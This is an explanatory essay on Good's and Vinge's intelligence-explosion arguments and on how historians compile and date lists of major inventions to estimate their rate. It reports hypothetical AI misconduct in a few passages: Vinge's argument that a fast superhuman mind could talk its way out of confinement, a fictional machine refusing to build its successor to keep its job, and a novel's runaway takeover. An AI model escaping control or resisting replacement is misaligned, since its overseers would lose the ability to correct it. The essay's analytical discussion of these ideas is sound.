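# The intelligence explosion as an accelerator of scientific discovery, and the historical rate of major inventions

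## What an intelligence explosion is, and what a rate of invention is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines repeatedly design better machines, with each generation speeding up the next. The phrase comes from a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. If one occurred, scientific research would presumably run far faster than it does today. Estimating how often major inventions would then appear requires a baseline rate and an acceleration factor. The baseline rate is the number of major inventions per year before any acceleration by AI, and the acceleration factor is the number by which AI multiplies that rate. Both depend on how inventions are defined and dated.

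### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and his paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one which "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows the definition takes only a few lines:

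1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, the process would repeat, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This conclusion extends to science at large because his definition of such a machine covers all intellectual activities, although the explosion itself concerns only the design of machines. A machine that can design its own successor can therefore also work on drugs or engines, and do it better than the people who do that work now.

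Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since having children is an easier way to make a human brain. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no basis for that figure. The second objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

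Later writers adopted Good's argument almost unchanged. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument. Good also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have since questioned this, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

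The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. The reasoning is fairly good for one round, because a machine that designs better than the people who built it should be able to improve on their work, unless their work is already close to some limit. But the four steps don't specify how large the improvement will be. Suppose the first machine beats its makers by ten points on some scale of design ability. If each later generation gains half as much as the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If every generation gains another ten points, the total grows without limit. The assumption that rules out the shrinking series is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky treats whether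 something like this is true as an open, quantitative problem.

There are good reasons to think a machine's efforts to improve itself might soon stall. Many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each further step of performance, and researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Yudkowsky counters that in human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is a gross simplification. His better point may be that human scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas a machine could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms.

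Good's argument also doesn't specify how long each step takes. Yudkowsky illustrates the role of timing with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms, and a multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. When k is above one, the reaction grows. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the promptly released neutrons alone had produced the same k, the doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, but the same arithmetic applies to any process whose output feeds back into it. The speed of growth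 depends on two separate quantities, the return per generation and the delay per generation.

Research could also speed up a great deal without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky separates Good's thesis from a general economic or technological speedup, and his example of such a speedup is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Once anyone can turn capital into skilled labour by buying more computers, the world economy in Hanson's equations doubles in a matter of months, even though no mind in the model is cleverer than an existing person. More researchers or faster ones can therefore accelerate research, as better ones can, so a large acceleration factor would not by itself be evidence that Good was right.

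### Discovery, invention and innovation

Measuring how often inventions appear requires dating each one, which is difficult. A discovery finds something that already exists, such as a substance or a natural law. In *Innovation*, the economist Jan Fagerberg (2003) defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and innovation as the first commercialization of that idea. Inventions can come from anywhere, including universities, but innovations come mostly from firms because they require production skills, finance and a way of reaching customers. Fagerberg notes that a lag of several decades between invention and innovation is not uncommon.

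Penicillin shows how far apart the events can lie. The dates below come from the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

| Date | Event | Years since the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 1928 | Alexander Fleming, in London, notices a clear zone around a mould on a dish of bacteria | 0 |
| June 1929 | Fleming publishes, with a passing mention of medical use | 0.8 |
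| 1940 | Howard Florey's group at Oxford shows that penicillin protects mice from a deadly infection | about 12 |
| 12 February 1941 | A first patient receives the Oxford penicillin | 12.4 |
| 1 March 1944 | Pfizer opens the first commercial plant for large-scale production in deep tanks | 15.5 |
| 15 March 1945 | American pharmacies stock the drug | 16.5 |
| 1 June 1946 | The British public can buy it on prescription | 17.7 |

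Penicillin was clearly discovered in 1928, but its invention is harder to date. Read literally, Fagerberg's definition puts it in 1929, when Fleming first hinted in print at a medical use, though a historian who wants a working drug would choose 1940 or 1941. The innovation could be dated to 1944, 1945 or, from a British point of view, 1946. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), a handbook for measuring innovation, requires only implementation, meaning that somebody puts the new thing into use or makes it available to others. That test would allow an earlier year, since armies were using penicillin before any shop sold it. Penicillin can therefore be correctly counted in either the 1920s or the 1940s.

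In a 1986 paper quoted by Fagerberg, Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg called it "a serious mistake" to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date, because later improvements may matter far more than the original version. Penicillin supports their view. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, and the price of 100,000 units fell from twenty dollars in 1943 to less than ten cents by 1949. Much of this improvement came from simple changes, such as feeding the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, which raised the yield tenfold.

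People who compile long lists of inventions adopt a dating rule without waiting for this argument to be settled. *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents* (Haustein and Neuwirth, 1982) usually dates an invention by its first major patent application and an innovation by first production or market introduction. Across its 182 cases, the average lag was 30.2 years, with a standard deviation of 26.1 years. The lag was seven years for conveyor-belt production and seventy-two for the accounting machine. Because the spread is nearly as large as the average, no standard correction will convert a list of invention dates into a list of innovation dates, or the reverse.

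Lists that follow the same dating rule can still give different dates. Alfred Kleinknecht compared three lists of innovations in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987) and often found different years for the same event, though most of the differences were small. In other cases the compilers had picked different events. For the steamship, one might use the first commercial success and another the first Atlantic crossing.

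Most long-run series count basic innovations, meaning the first commercial introductions of radically new products or processes. "Major invention" is a looser term for any invention that a historian or economist considers important enough to list, so the count depends on the compiler's threshold for importance.

### Rates, intervals and the time one result takes

A rate is a count divided by a length of time. A hypothetical list with 20 entries spread over 100 years has a rate of 0.2 entries a year. The average interval between entries is the inverse of the rate, five years. An acceleration factor multiplies the rate and divides the interval. With a factor of ten, the list would gain two entries a year, or one every six months. With a factor of a thousand, it would gain 200 a year, or one roughly every 44 hours.

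The choice between invention dates and innovation dates can change a rate as well as shift it in time. If the lag between invention and product launch were always 30 years, the innovations would repeat the pattern of the inventions 30 years later. But suppose inventors produced one major invention a year from 1900 to 1940, while the lag shrank steadily from 30 years to 10. The innovations would then fall between 1930 and 1950, and a list of them would show a rate of two a year even though inventors had not sped up.

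Inventions can also cluster by chance. In the simplest model, a Poisson process, inventions occur at a given average rate and one neither hastens nor delays the next, but luck alone still produces gaps and bunches. Bert de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, built on this model to analyse yearly counts from 1764 to 1976. A decade with many inventions is weak evidence of faster inventing until someone has checked how often luck would produce one.

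The interval between results is also different from the time each result takes, and people easily confuse the two when they talk about breakthroughs every day or every hour. Suppose a thousand research teams each need a year to reach a major result and start again as soon as they finish. If their starting dates are spread evenly across the year, the world gets a thousand results a year, or nearly three a day, about nine hours apart on average. Each result still takes a year, so anyone who poses a new question today will wait a year for the answer, however many older questions are answered in the meantime.

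In general, the rate equals the number of projects under way, times the share that succeed, divided by the time each one takes. If only one project in ten succeeded, the thousand teams would produce a result every three or four days. Doubling the number of teams halves the interval between results but leaves the wait for any particular answer at a year, while doubling the speed of each team halves both. Both changes double the rate, so an acceleration factor of two doesn't show whether a patient with an untreatable disease would get a treatment sooner.

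Extra workers could have sped up only some parts of the penicillin work. The search for a more productive mould was easy to divide. Soil samples reached a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, from all over the world, and the best strain turned up on a cantaloupe from a local fruit market. More searchers would probably have found a good one sooner. But Florey's group could not treat patients before it had learned to extract and purify the drug. Its first patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander, recovered remarkably within days and then died because the supply ran out. A thousand more teams working on other drugs would have raised the world's rate of invention without getting him more penicillin.

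Inventions depend on one another in the same way. Leonardo da Vinci reportedly had some advanced ideas for an aeroplane, but Fagerberg notes that they came to nothing because he lacked suitable materials, production skills and, above all, a source of power, which the internal combustion engine eventually supplied. More people designing wings would not have produced the aeroplane sooner unless some of them had worked on engines instead.

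## Vinge's argument that progress would run away

Vernor Vinge extended Good's argument from the design of machines to the pace of technology in general. Good had not said how long each generation of machines would need to design the next. In an essay presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge argued that these steps would keep getting shorter, and he gave dates and durations.

### Where the idea came from

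In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, which he doesn't date. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. The summary doesn't mention intelligent machines, and Vinge acknowledged that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

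Vinge's own version dates from 1982. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled realizing during a panel that things would change very soon after anyone achieved a human-equivalent intelligence. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the outcome would be in some sense unknowable. He published this idea in a short article for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the article, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that a writer could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between.

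In the 1993 essay, Vinge called the process a "runaway" and used the phrase "intelligence explosion" only when quoting Good's paper, though people sometimes credit Vinge with that phrase too.

### The premises

Vinge did not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. People will soon create greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of four routes. Computers may become superhumanly intelligent, large networks may "wake up" together with their users, interfaces may bind people and computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, or biologists may improve the human brain.
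2. When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster.
3. Progress includes making still more intelligent minds, and these will arrive on a still shorter time scale.
4. So the process will repeat and accelerate, until people can no longer control it.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But the routes are not fully independent. The first three depend on better computer hardware, and in notes added in 2003, Vinge (2013) conceded in *Technological Singularity* that the fourth does too, indirectly. A long stall in hardware would therefore delay all four.

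The routes also differ in how well they support premise 3. Programmers can copy and revise software within days, but a genetically improved child needs about twenty years before it can design an improved child of its own. A runaway on a shrinking time scale more or less requires that the improving part of the mind be a machine.

In support of premise 3, Vinge wrote only that there "seems no reason why" progress would not include creating better minds more quickly. Suppose the first superhuman designers take two years to produce successors that work twice as fast. If the next design job is equally hard, it takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and in theory an infinite series of generations takes four years in total. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, objected to the assumption that the job stays equally hard. If it becomes twice as hard each time, every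 generation takes two years and progress does not accelerate. If it becomes only 1.5 times as hard, each generation takes three quarters as long as the last, and the series takes eight years in total. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether the designers improve faster than their task gets harder, and Vinge offered no evidence on that.

Hanson did offer some. Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also pointed out that a single reduction in the time needed for calculations should raise output once, not make it grow faster forever. These points show that a field's pace can stay the same even when its researchers become cleverer, but they don't rule out runaway progress, because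 people in these examples still did most of the thinking and their brains stayed the same.

### The analogy with natural selection

Vinge supported premise 2 with a comparison from evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a design by letting animals live or die with it. In Vinge's words, "the world acts as its own simulator". People can instead imagine the results of trying something, and drop most bad ideas without building them. He estimated that they solve many problems thousands of times faster this way. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals.

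Suppose natural selection needs 100,000 years to solve some problem. A thousandfold gain in speed cuts that to 100 years, and a second would cut it to about five weeks. But Vinge cited no source for the size of the first gain and gave no figure for the second.

The comparison fits research in which the investigator already has everything the simulation needs. Mathematics is like this, and so is much of programming, because a computer can test a new algorithm by running it. Engineers who work with well-understood materials come close, because they can calculate how a bridge will carry its load and reject many designs before building one.

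It fits much less well when a discovery depends on an unknown fact about the world. In 1928 nobody could have worked out in their head that a particular mould would kill bacteria, and Fleming had to see it happen. A faster thinker might well have seen the medical use at once and saved most of the twelve years before the Oxford group's experiment on mice, but the mice would have taken just as long to recover. Another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", argued more generally that minds must still run experiments and wait for the results, however fast they think.

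Vinge compares natural selection with human thought alone, which makes it easy to overlook that scientists alternate between thinking and testing. When they test, the world still acts as its own simulator. Vinge wrote that people solve "many problems" faster, which leaves room for exceptions, but he didn't discuss how many important problems in medicine or materials might be among them.

General language also separates people from other animals, and Hanson gave it more weight than faster simulation because it let people spread improvements in tools and farming from one group to another. If he was right, part of the human advantage over natural selection came from sharing solutions. That would probably strengthen Vinge's argument, since machines can copy knowledge far more easily than people can teach it.

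### A million years, and a matter of hours

Vinge's most quoted claim about time is that developments once expected only in "a million years" (if ever) would probably happen in the twenty-first century. The quotation marks and the "if ever" suggest that he was using the everyday phrase for something remote. He had not estimated how much people would invent in a million years, so the acceleration factor of 10,000 that a literal reading gives (a million years of progress in a hundred) is not an estimate of how much faster progress would be.

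Directly after that claim, Vinge added in parentheses that the novelist Greg Bear "paints a picture" of major changes happening in a matter of hours. He was referring to "Blood Music", a story in the June 1983 issue of the magazine *Analog*, which Bear expanded into a 1985 novel with the same title. Vinge did not derive a figure from the story. He left the remark out of a shorter version from the same year, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, and the rest of the argument is the same without it.

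In the novel, as HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (6)* summarizes it, a biotechnologist turns his own white blood cells into simple computers and, when his employers order him to destroy them, injects them into his bloodstream. The cells become self-aware, alter their own genetic material, form a civilization and then absorb the life of North America. They also gain extraordinary powers, at one point stopping nuclear weapons from exploding. This is roughly the kind of runaway Vinge meant, since the cells redesign themselves. But the book describes a rapid biological takeover, which a novelist can pace to suit the plot, and it contains no series of discoveries from which to calculate the interval between them.

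Vinge later called a very quick transition a hard takeoff and a gradual one a soft takeoff. His figures for a hard takeoff varied.

| When Vinge wrote | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | "a matter of hours" in Bear's story; a day or two, or a month or two, in his own account | not discussed |
| 2003 | a few hundred hours | decades, perhaps more than a century |
| April 2005 | a few days or a few hours | years |
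| September 2005 | perhaps less than 100 hours | years |

The 2005 figures come from the slides of two lectures by Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* and *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. In 2003 and in September 2005 he again used Bear's story as the example, with a different number of hours each time, which suggests that the figure was an illustration rather than a calculation. His thesis does not depend on the number of hours, since a soft takeoff lasting a century would also meet his definition of the Singularity.

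All of these figures describe how long the whole transition lasts. They do not imply a breakthrough every hour, because a transition of 100 hours could contain one decisive discovery or ten thousand. The rate of discovery has to be calculated separately.

Vinge's definition also makes it hard to derive a rate of invention from his argument. He described the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", and a forecast that multiplies the historical number of inventions per year by some factor is such a model. One of the 1998 commentators separated three claims that Vinge tends to treat as one, and called them Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Only Verticality, the claim of very steep progress, concerns how often inventions appear, and it could be true even if people could still foresee a good deal. Hanson thought they could, and begged Vinge to disavow the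 word "unknowable".

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could exceed a human one. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, though he admitted it is hard to say precisely what that would be like.

Vinge introduced the weak kind to argue that nobody could keep such a mind confined. If you were locked in a house by people who thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, you would surely, over some years of your own time, find advice to give them that would incidentally set you free. A year of your thinking would take 32 seconds of outside time. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but one week would give it some 19,000 years of thinking. It would also find laboratory work very tedious, since a one-day experiment would seem to last about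 2,700 years.

Vinge doubted that speed alone would bring insight. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He plainly thought it would not, although he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. A mind that lacks the concepts for a problem may never solve it, however long it works. He therefore thought that strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

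This fits awkwardly with his comparison with evolution. Human thought differed in kind from natural selection because people could model the world in their heads, but as he describes it there, machines would only run the same simulations faster. By his own reasoning about the dog, that extra speed might not produce a comparable change.

The comparison with a dog may be too pessimistic for science. Dogs do no research at any speed, but people do, and a thousand years of human thinking has produced a great deal. A fast human-like mind should therefore speed up any work in which thinking is the slow part. The commentator who expected a surge argued similarly that a few very fast minds of human quality would make little difference, since people can already divide a problem among many heads, but that millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" without a sudden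 break. If so, weak superhumanity could raise the rate of invention considerably, but a runaway would require something more.

### Signs that would count against the thesis

Vinge described what people should expect to see if he was wrong. His main doubt in 1993 was about hardware. At an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case those computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

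If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and they would probably regard the period as a golden age, although progress would be over. Chip makers did largely stop raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot. They went on adding transistors and processors, so this was not the failure Vinge had described.

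By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organize it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this law, hardware ten times better adds one unit of useful performance, and hardware a million times better adds only six. Exponential progress in chips would then produce only steady progress in what computers can do, and premise 3 would fail.

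Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how progress might stall instead. In his scenario, ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly, and customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can exploit them. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is near. Materials research then stagnates too, partly because it lacks new computers. Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe.

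In 2003 Vinge named two trends to watch: progress with large software projects, and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel computers. The second trend has advanced as his thesis requires. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain and run on thousands of processors at once. Their developers train them instead of programming their behaviour line by line.

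In the essay's abstract, Vinge also predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a period that ended in March 2023. In the text he was more careful, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still thought that range reasonable. He based it largely on the trend in hardware, so it is a forecast about premise 1 only. If nobody has built a greater-than-human intelligence by the end of 2030, the forecast will have failed, but premises 2 and 3 will remain untested because they concern what happens once such a mind exists.

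## How lists of major inventions are made

Estimates of how often major inventions appeared before machines did any research rely on lists that economists and historians compiled by hand, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. Vinge gave no figure for this baseline rate.

Most compilers of these lists wanted to settle an argument about whether major innovations cluster in time, not to measure their rate. In the 1920s Nikolai Kondratieff proposed that economies speed up and slow down in waves of about fifty years. In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter attributed each upswing to radical innovations, and a year later Simon Kuznets objected that nobody had shown that such innovations clustered. Economists needed long lists of dated innovations to test whether they did.

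A list of major innovations can be good enough for studying waves of innovation and still give a poor estimate of the rate. If a compiler missed half of all major innovations at random, busy decades would still tend to look busier than quiet ones, but the estimated rate would be half the true value. Marchetti (1980), who studied these waves in *Society as a Learning System*, wrote that completeness was not important "provided the selection of the cases is reasonably random". That is fair for studying waves, but estimating a baseline rate requires a list that is complete as well as unbiased.

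### Who compiled the lists

The oldest of these lists, which was not made to study waves, comes from *The Sources of Invention* (Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, 1969; first published in 1958). The book collected case histories of inventions from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, it aimed to find out how much individuals, firms of different sizes and universities had each contributed. It covered about sixty inventions, from acrylic fibres to the zip fastener, and in more than half of them individuals working on their own behalf had done much of the pioneering. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* gives the number as sixty-one, leaving out atomic energy. Sixty cases are plenty for comparing lone inventors with company laboratories, since the comparison did not require every important invention.

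Gerhard Mensch published the first well-known list of basic innovations in 1975. He argued that they cluster in depressions, because firms take up risky new technologies only when the old ones stop making money. Kleinknecht (1987) explains in *Basic Innovations, Radically New Products, Major Innovations* that Mensch separated basic innovations from improvement innovations and from "pseudo-innovations", the changes firms make to a product when they can no longer really improve it. A basic innovation had to start a new industry, so the gramophone qualified but later improvements to it did not.

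Marchetti reprinted Mensch's list in three tables, with a year of invention and a year of innovation for each entry. The innovations run from 1796 to 1955. The length of the list is uncertain. The tables contain 111 entries, while Haustein and Neuwirth put Mensch's total at 90. Kleinknecht counted 133 between 1800 and 1968, after replacing the twentieth-century part with a version that three of Mensch's critics had revised.

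Haustein and Neuwirth were looking for regular cycles in production, energy use and innovation. They started with Mensch's 90 entries and added others to reach 182. Haustein and Neuwirth (2006) later archived the data, which cover 1738 to 1979, as *Long Waves of the International Industrial Production, Consumption of Energy, Innovations, Inventions*. J. J. van Duijn, whose book *The Long Wave in Economic Life* appeared in 1983, thought the spread of innovations mattered more than their first appearance. His categories were broader than Mensch's and included products that created new industries, major new products in existing industries, and new processes in established sectors such as steel and oil refining. For 1800 to 1968, Kleinknecht counted 158 entries in van Duijn's list and 170 in Haustein and Neuwirth's.

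In 1981 Kleinknecht had used a shorter list of important innovations, which he derived from a 1972 study by K. B. Mahdavi. In 1987 he instead combined the three longer lists into what he called a "supersample", counting each innovation once for every list that included it. He meant this as a rough weighting, since an innovation is probably basic if three people independently call it that.

But the three lists were not independent. Van Duijn knew Mensch's work when he compiled his own list, as did Haustein and Neuwirth. Mensch, in turn, had taken much of his twentieth-century material from Jewkes and his colleagues. An entry could therefore pass from a 1958 book about who invents things into a 1975 list of basic innovations, then into a 1982 list, and receive several votes in the supersample. Kleinknecht found that Mensch's list overlapped strongly with both of the others, while those two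 overlapped only modestly with each other. He also noted that the later compilers had left out some of Mensch's cases, which suggests that they did not copy him blindly.

### Merging two lists into one

The series that later statisticians have used most comes from Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen. In Silverberg and Verspagen's *Breaking the waves* (2003), they built a new series out of earlier ones to test whether basic innovations cluster. De Groot and Franses, who took over the series, describe how they made it:

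1. They merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's. They left out Kleinknecht's data, which covered too short a period.
2. They counted an innovation once, whether it was on one list or both.
3. Where the two lists gave different years, they used the earlier one.
4. They gave every innovation the same weight.

The result is a count for each of the 213 years from 1764 to 1976, ranging from zero to eight.

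The statistical method requires equal weights because a Poisson process counts separate events. If one widely recognized innovation were counted three times, the model would treat it as a cluster of three. Kleinknecht's procedure also inflates the total. The three lists he added together have 461 entries for 1800 to 1968, but he puts the number of cases at 311, presumably after removing duplicates. A rate based on all 461 entries would be almost 50% higher than one based on 311.

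The merged list is looser than either original because it includes every innovation that at least one compiler thought basic. The two lists overlap only modestly, so requiring both compilers to agree would have produced a much shorter list. Kleinknecht tried something similar with his three lists by removing every innovation that only one compiler had named, and the waves looked much the same. A stricter rule therefore reduces the number of innovations but seems to have little effect on their timing.

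To count shared entries only once, the person merging the lists must also recognize when two entries are the same invention. Compilers chose two different milestones for the steamship, and it counts twice if these are treated as separate events. Mensch's list has this kind of repetition even before any merging, with "arc lights" given an innovation date of 1844 and "arc lamp" a date of 1873.

Silverberg and Verspagen merged two other lists, but most of Mensch's list probably entered the combined series anyway, because Haustein and Neuwirth had included it. Any faults in Mensch's choices can therefore still affect the combined series.

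### Choosing what to include

There is no agreed test for whether an innovation is basic. *Putting Things Together* (Kleinknecht, 1987) acknowledges that no precise definition has yet been found, and *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), a survey of the debate, notes that compilers have mostly relied on expert opinion. Experts know some industries better than others. They may also search more carefully in the periods that interest them, which would make innovations appear to cluster in those periods even if they did not.

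John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete made the best-known criticism of this kind in 1981. They questioned whether Mensch's source, the book by Jewkes and colleagues, was representative, and how he had picked and dated cases from it. As Silverberg summarizes the objection, the book was never meant to be a representative sample and dealt more with invention than with innovation, and Mensch had used it somewhat arbitrarily.

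This was a serious problem for Mensch, because his argument depended on when innovations reached the market. A sample of interesting inventions might happen to over-represent the 1930s. Kleinknecht, who was sympathetic to the idea of waves, concluded that the critics were right. The original list had too few innovations from the early years of economic upswings, and with better data, Mensch's narrow clusters in the depths of depressions became broad waves.

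Some of Mensch's choices look odd today. The tables that Marchetti reprinted have separate entries for two cotton pickers, the Campbell and the Rust, and one for Cinerama, a system for projecting films on a very wide screen. They include the transistor but have no separate entry for the computer, the aeroplane or the motor car, all of which Haustein and Neuwirth added. The 1958 book, Mensch's list and Haustein and Neuwirth's list all include the zip fastener.

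Mensch's invention dates have a less visible bias. He matched every invention to an innovation and left out inventions that never reached the market, so his dates can show only how fast people were inventing things that later sold, not the overall rate of invention.

### Choosing a date

Mensch dated the invention of the locomotive to 1769 and its innovation to 1824. The chronology behind these dates, which Marchetti reproduces, offers several alternatives:

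| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1769 | James Watt's low-pressure steam engine |
| 1770 | Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam-driven gun carriage |
| 1801 | Richard Trevithick starts work on locomotives |
| 1811 | John Blenkinsop's first toothed-gear locomotive |
| 1813 | William Hedley's locomotive on rails |
| 1814 | George Stephenson starts work |
| 1824 | Stephenson builds the first locomotive factory |
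| 1825 | Stephenson opens the Stockton and Darlington line |

Mensch dated the invention of the locomotive from Watt's engine, which was not a locomotive, and the innovation from a factory, which put 55 years between them. Someone who started with Trevithick and ended with Hedley would get 12 years from the same chronology. The innovation could reasonably be dated anywhere between 1811 and 1825. An error of this size hardly changes a rate averaged over two centuries, but it can easily move an innovation from one decade to the next.

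Silverberg and Verspagen's rule of taking the earliest date is consistent, but it shifts dates earlier whenever the compilers disagree. It affects only innovations on both lists, so an innovation that one compiler dated late and the other omitted keeps its late date.

Penicillin shows how such errors get into the data. Mensch's list dates its invention to 1922 and its innovation to 1941. The first date must be wrong, because Fleming didn't notice the mould until 1928. It may come from confusion with his earlier work on lysozyme, which also kills bacteria. The second is the year the first patient was treated at Oxford, in a medical trial, whereas the list's innovation dates are supposed to mark commercial introductions.

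Haustein and Neuwirth's list of 182 innovations has separate entries for "antibiotics" and streptomycin, which is an antibiotic, but none for penicillin. Anyone who merges their list with one that includes penicillin must decide whether "antibiotics" refers to the same event. If they treat the two entries as different, a single drug counts as two innovations.

All these lists also date an innovation by its introduction, though its main effects may come decades later. Clark, Freeman and Soete argued that the period in which an innovation spreads matters more to the economy than the year of its launch. Counting introductions is still the right way to calculate a rate of invention, but that rate does not measure how fast people's lives were changing.

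### Giving every invention the same weight

The combined series gives every innovation equal weight, so the computer counts for as much as baking powder. De Groot and Franses call this an important shortcoming, because theories of long waves depend on a few innovations being large enough to move a whole economy.

Haustein and Neuwirth had tried to avoid this. They graded each innovation on two seven-step scales, one for its range of application and one for its scientific and technological level. Each step up either scale multiplied the score by about 1.47, so scores ranged from 1 to 100. Conveyor-belt production scored 46 and the accounting machine 21, so a decade that produced only the conveyor belt would score higher than one that produced two innovations rated the same as the accounting machine.

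The scores look more exact than they are. Haustein and Neuwirth assumed the multiplying rule instead of deriving it from data, and admitted that they often had trouble placing an innovation on the grid. With a different rule, the conveyor belt might have scored ten times as high as the accounting machine. Giving every innovation equal weight is crude, but everyone can see how the weighting works.

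The choice matters because inventions differ so much in size. Silverberg argues that innovations range continuously from a great many small ones to a few enormous ones, with no natural boundary between incremental and radical. If so, most inventions on any list will have only just qualified, and the number of entries will be a very poor measure of their combined importance.

### Recent inventions

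Compilers tend to undercount major inventions from the most recent years, because an invention takes time to prove important. Kleinknecht found a lower rate of major innovations for 1962 to 1968 than for the decades before, but called this only a very preliminary sign of decline, since people can often tell major innovations from minor ones only in retrospect. He still expected the 1960s and 1970s to turn out to be a poor period.

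The last innovation in Mensch's list, published in 1975, is the polyester fibre Terylene, which he dated to 1955. Part of the twenty-year gap comes from his use of a book from 1958, so the gap should not be read as a halt in innovation. The invention dates end even earlier, in 1941, because he included an invention only if it had reached the market. Haustein and Neuwirth found that this took about thirty years on average, so a list of this kind will always include fewer inventions from the decades just before it was compiled.

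Compilers can also make the opposite mistake, by including too many inventions from whatever field seems exciting when they write. Haustein and Neuwirth's 1982 list of 182 inventions has more than a dozen from computing and semiconductors. These include the computer, the transistor, the integrated circuit, the minicomputer, the microcomputer, the electronic calculator, the microprocessor, the 16-bit microprocessor and a 16,384-bit memory chip. A historian today would probably combine several of these into one entry. The steam engine has only one entry, although engineers improved it for more than a century.

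The two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Silverberg and Verspagen's series ends in 1976, only six or seven years before its two source lists appeared, so its last two decades are the least reliable. Those decades would also be the most useful for judging whether invention was speeding up or slowing down.

### Where to draw the line

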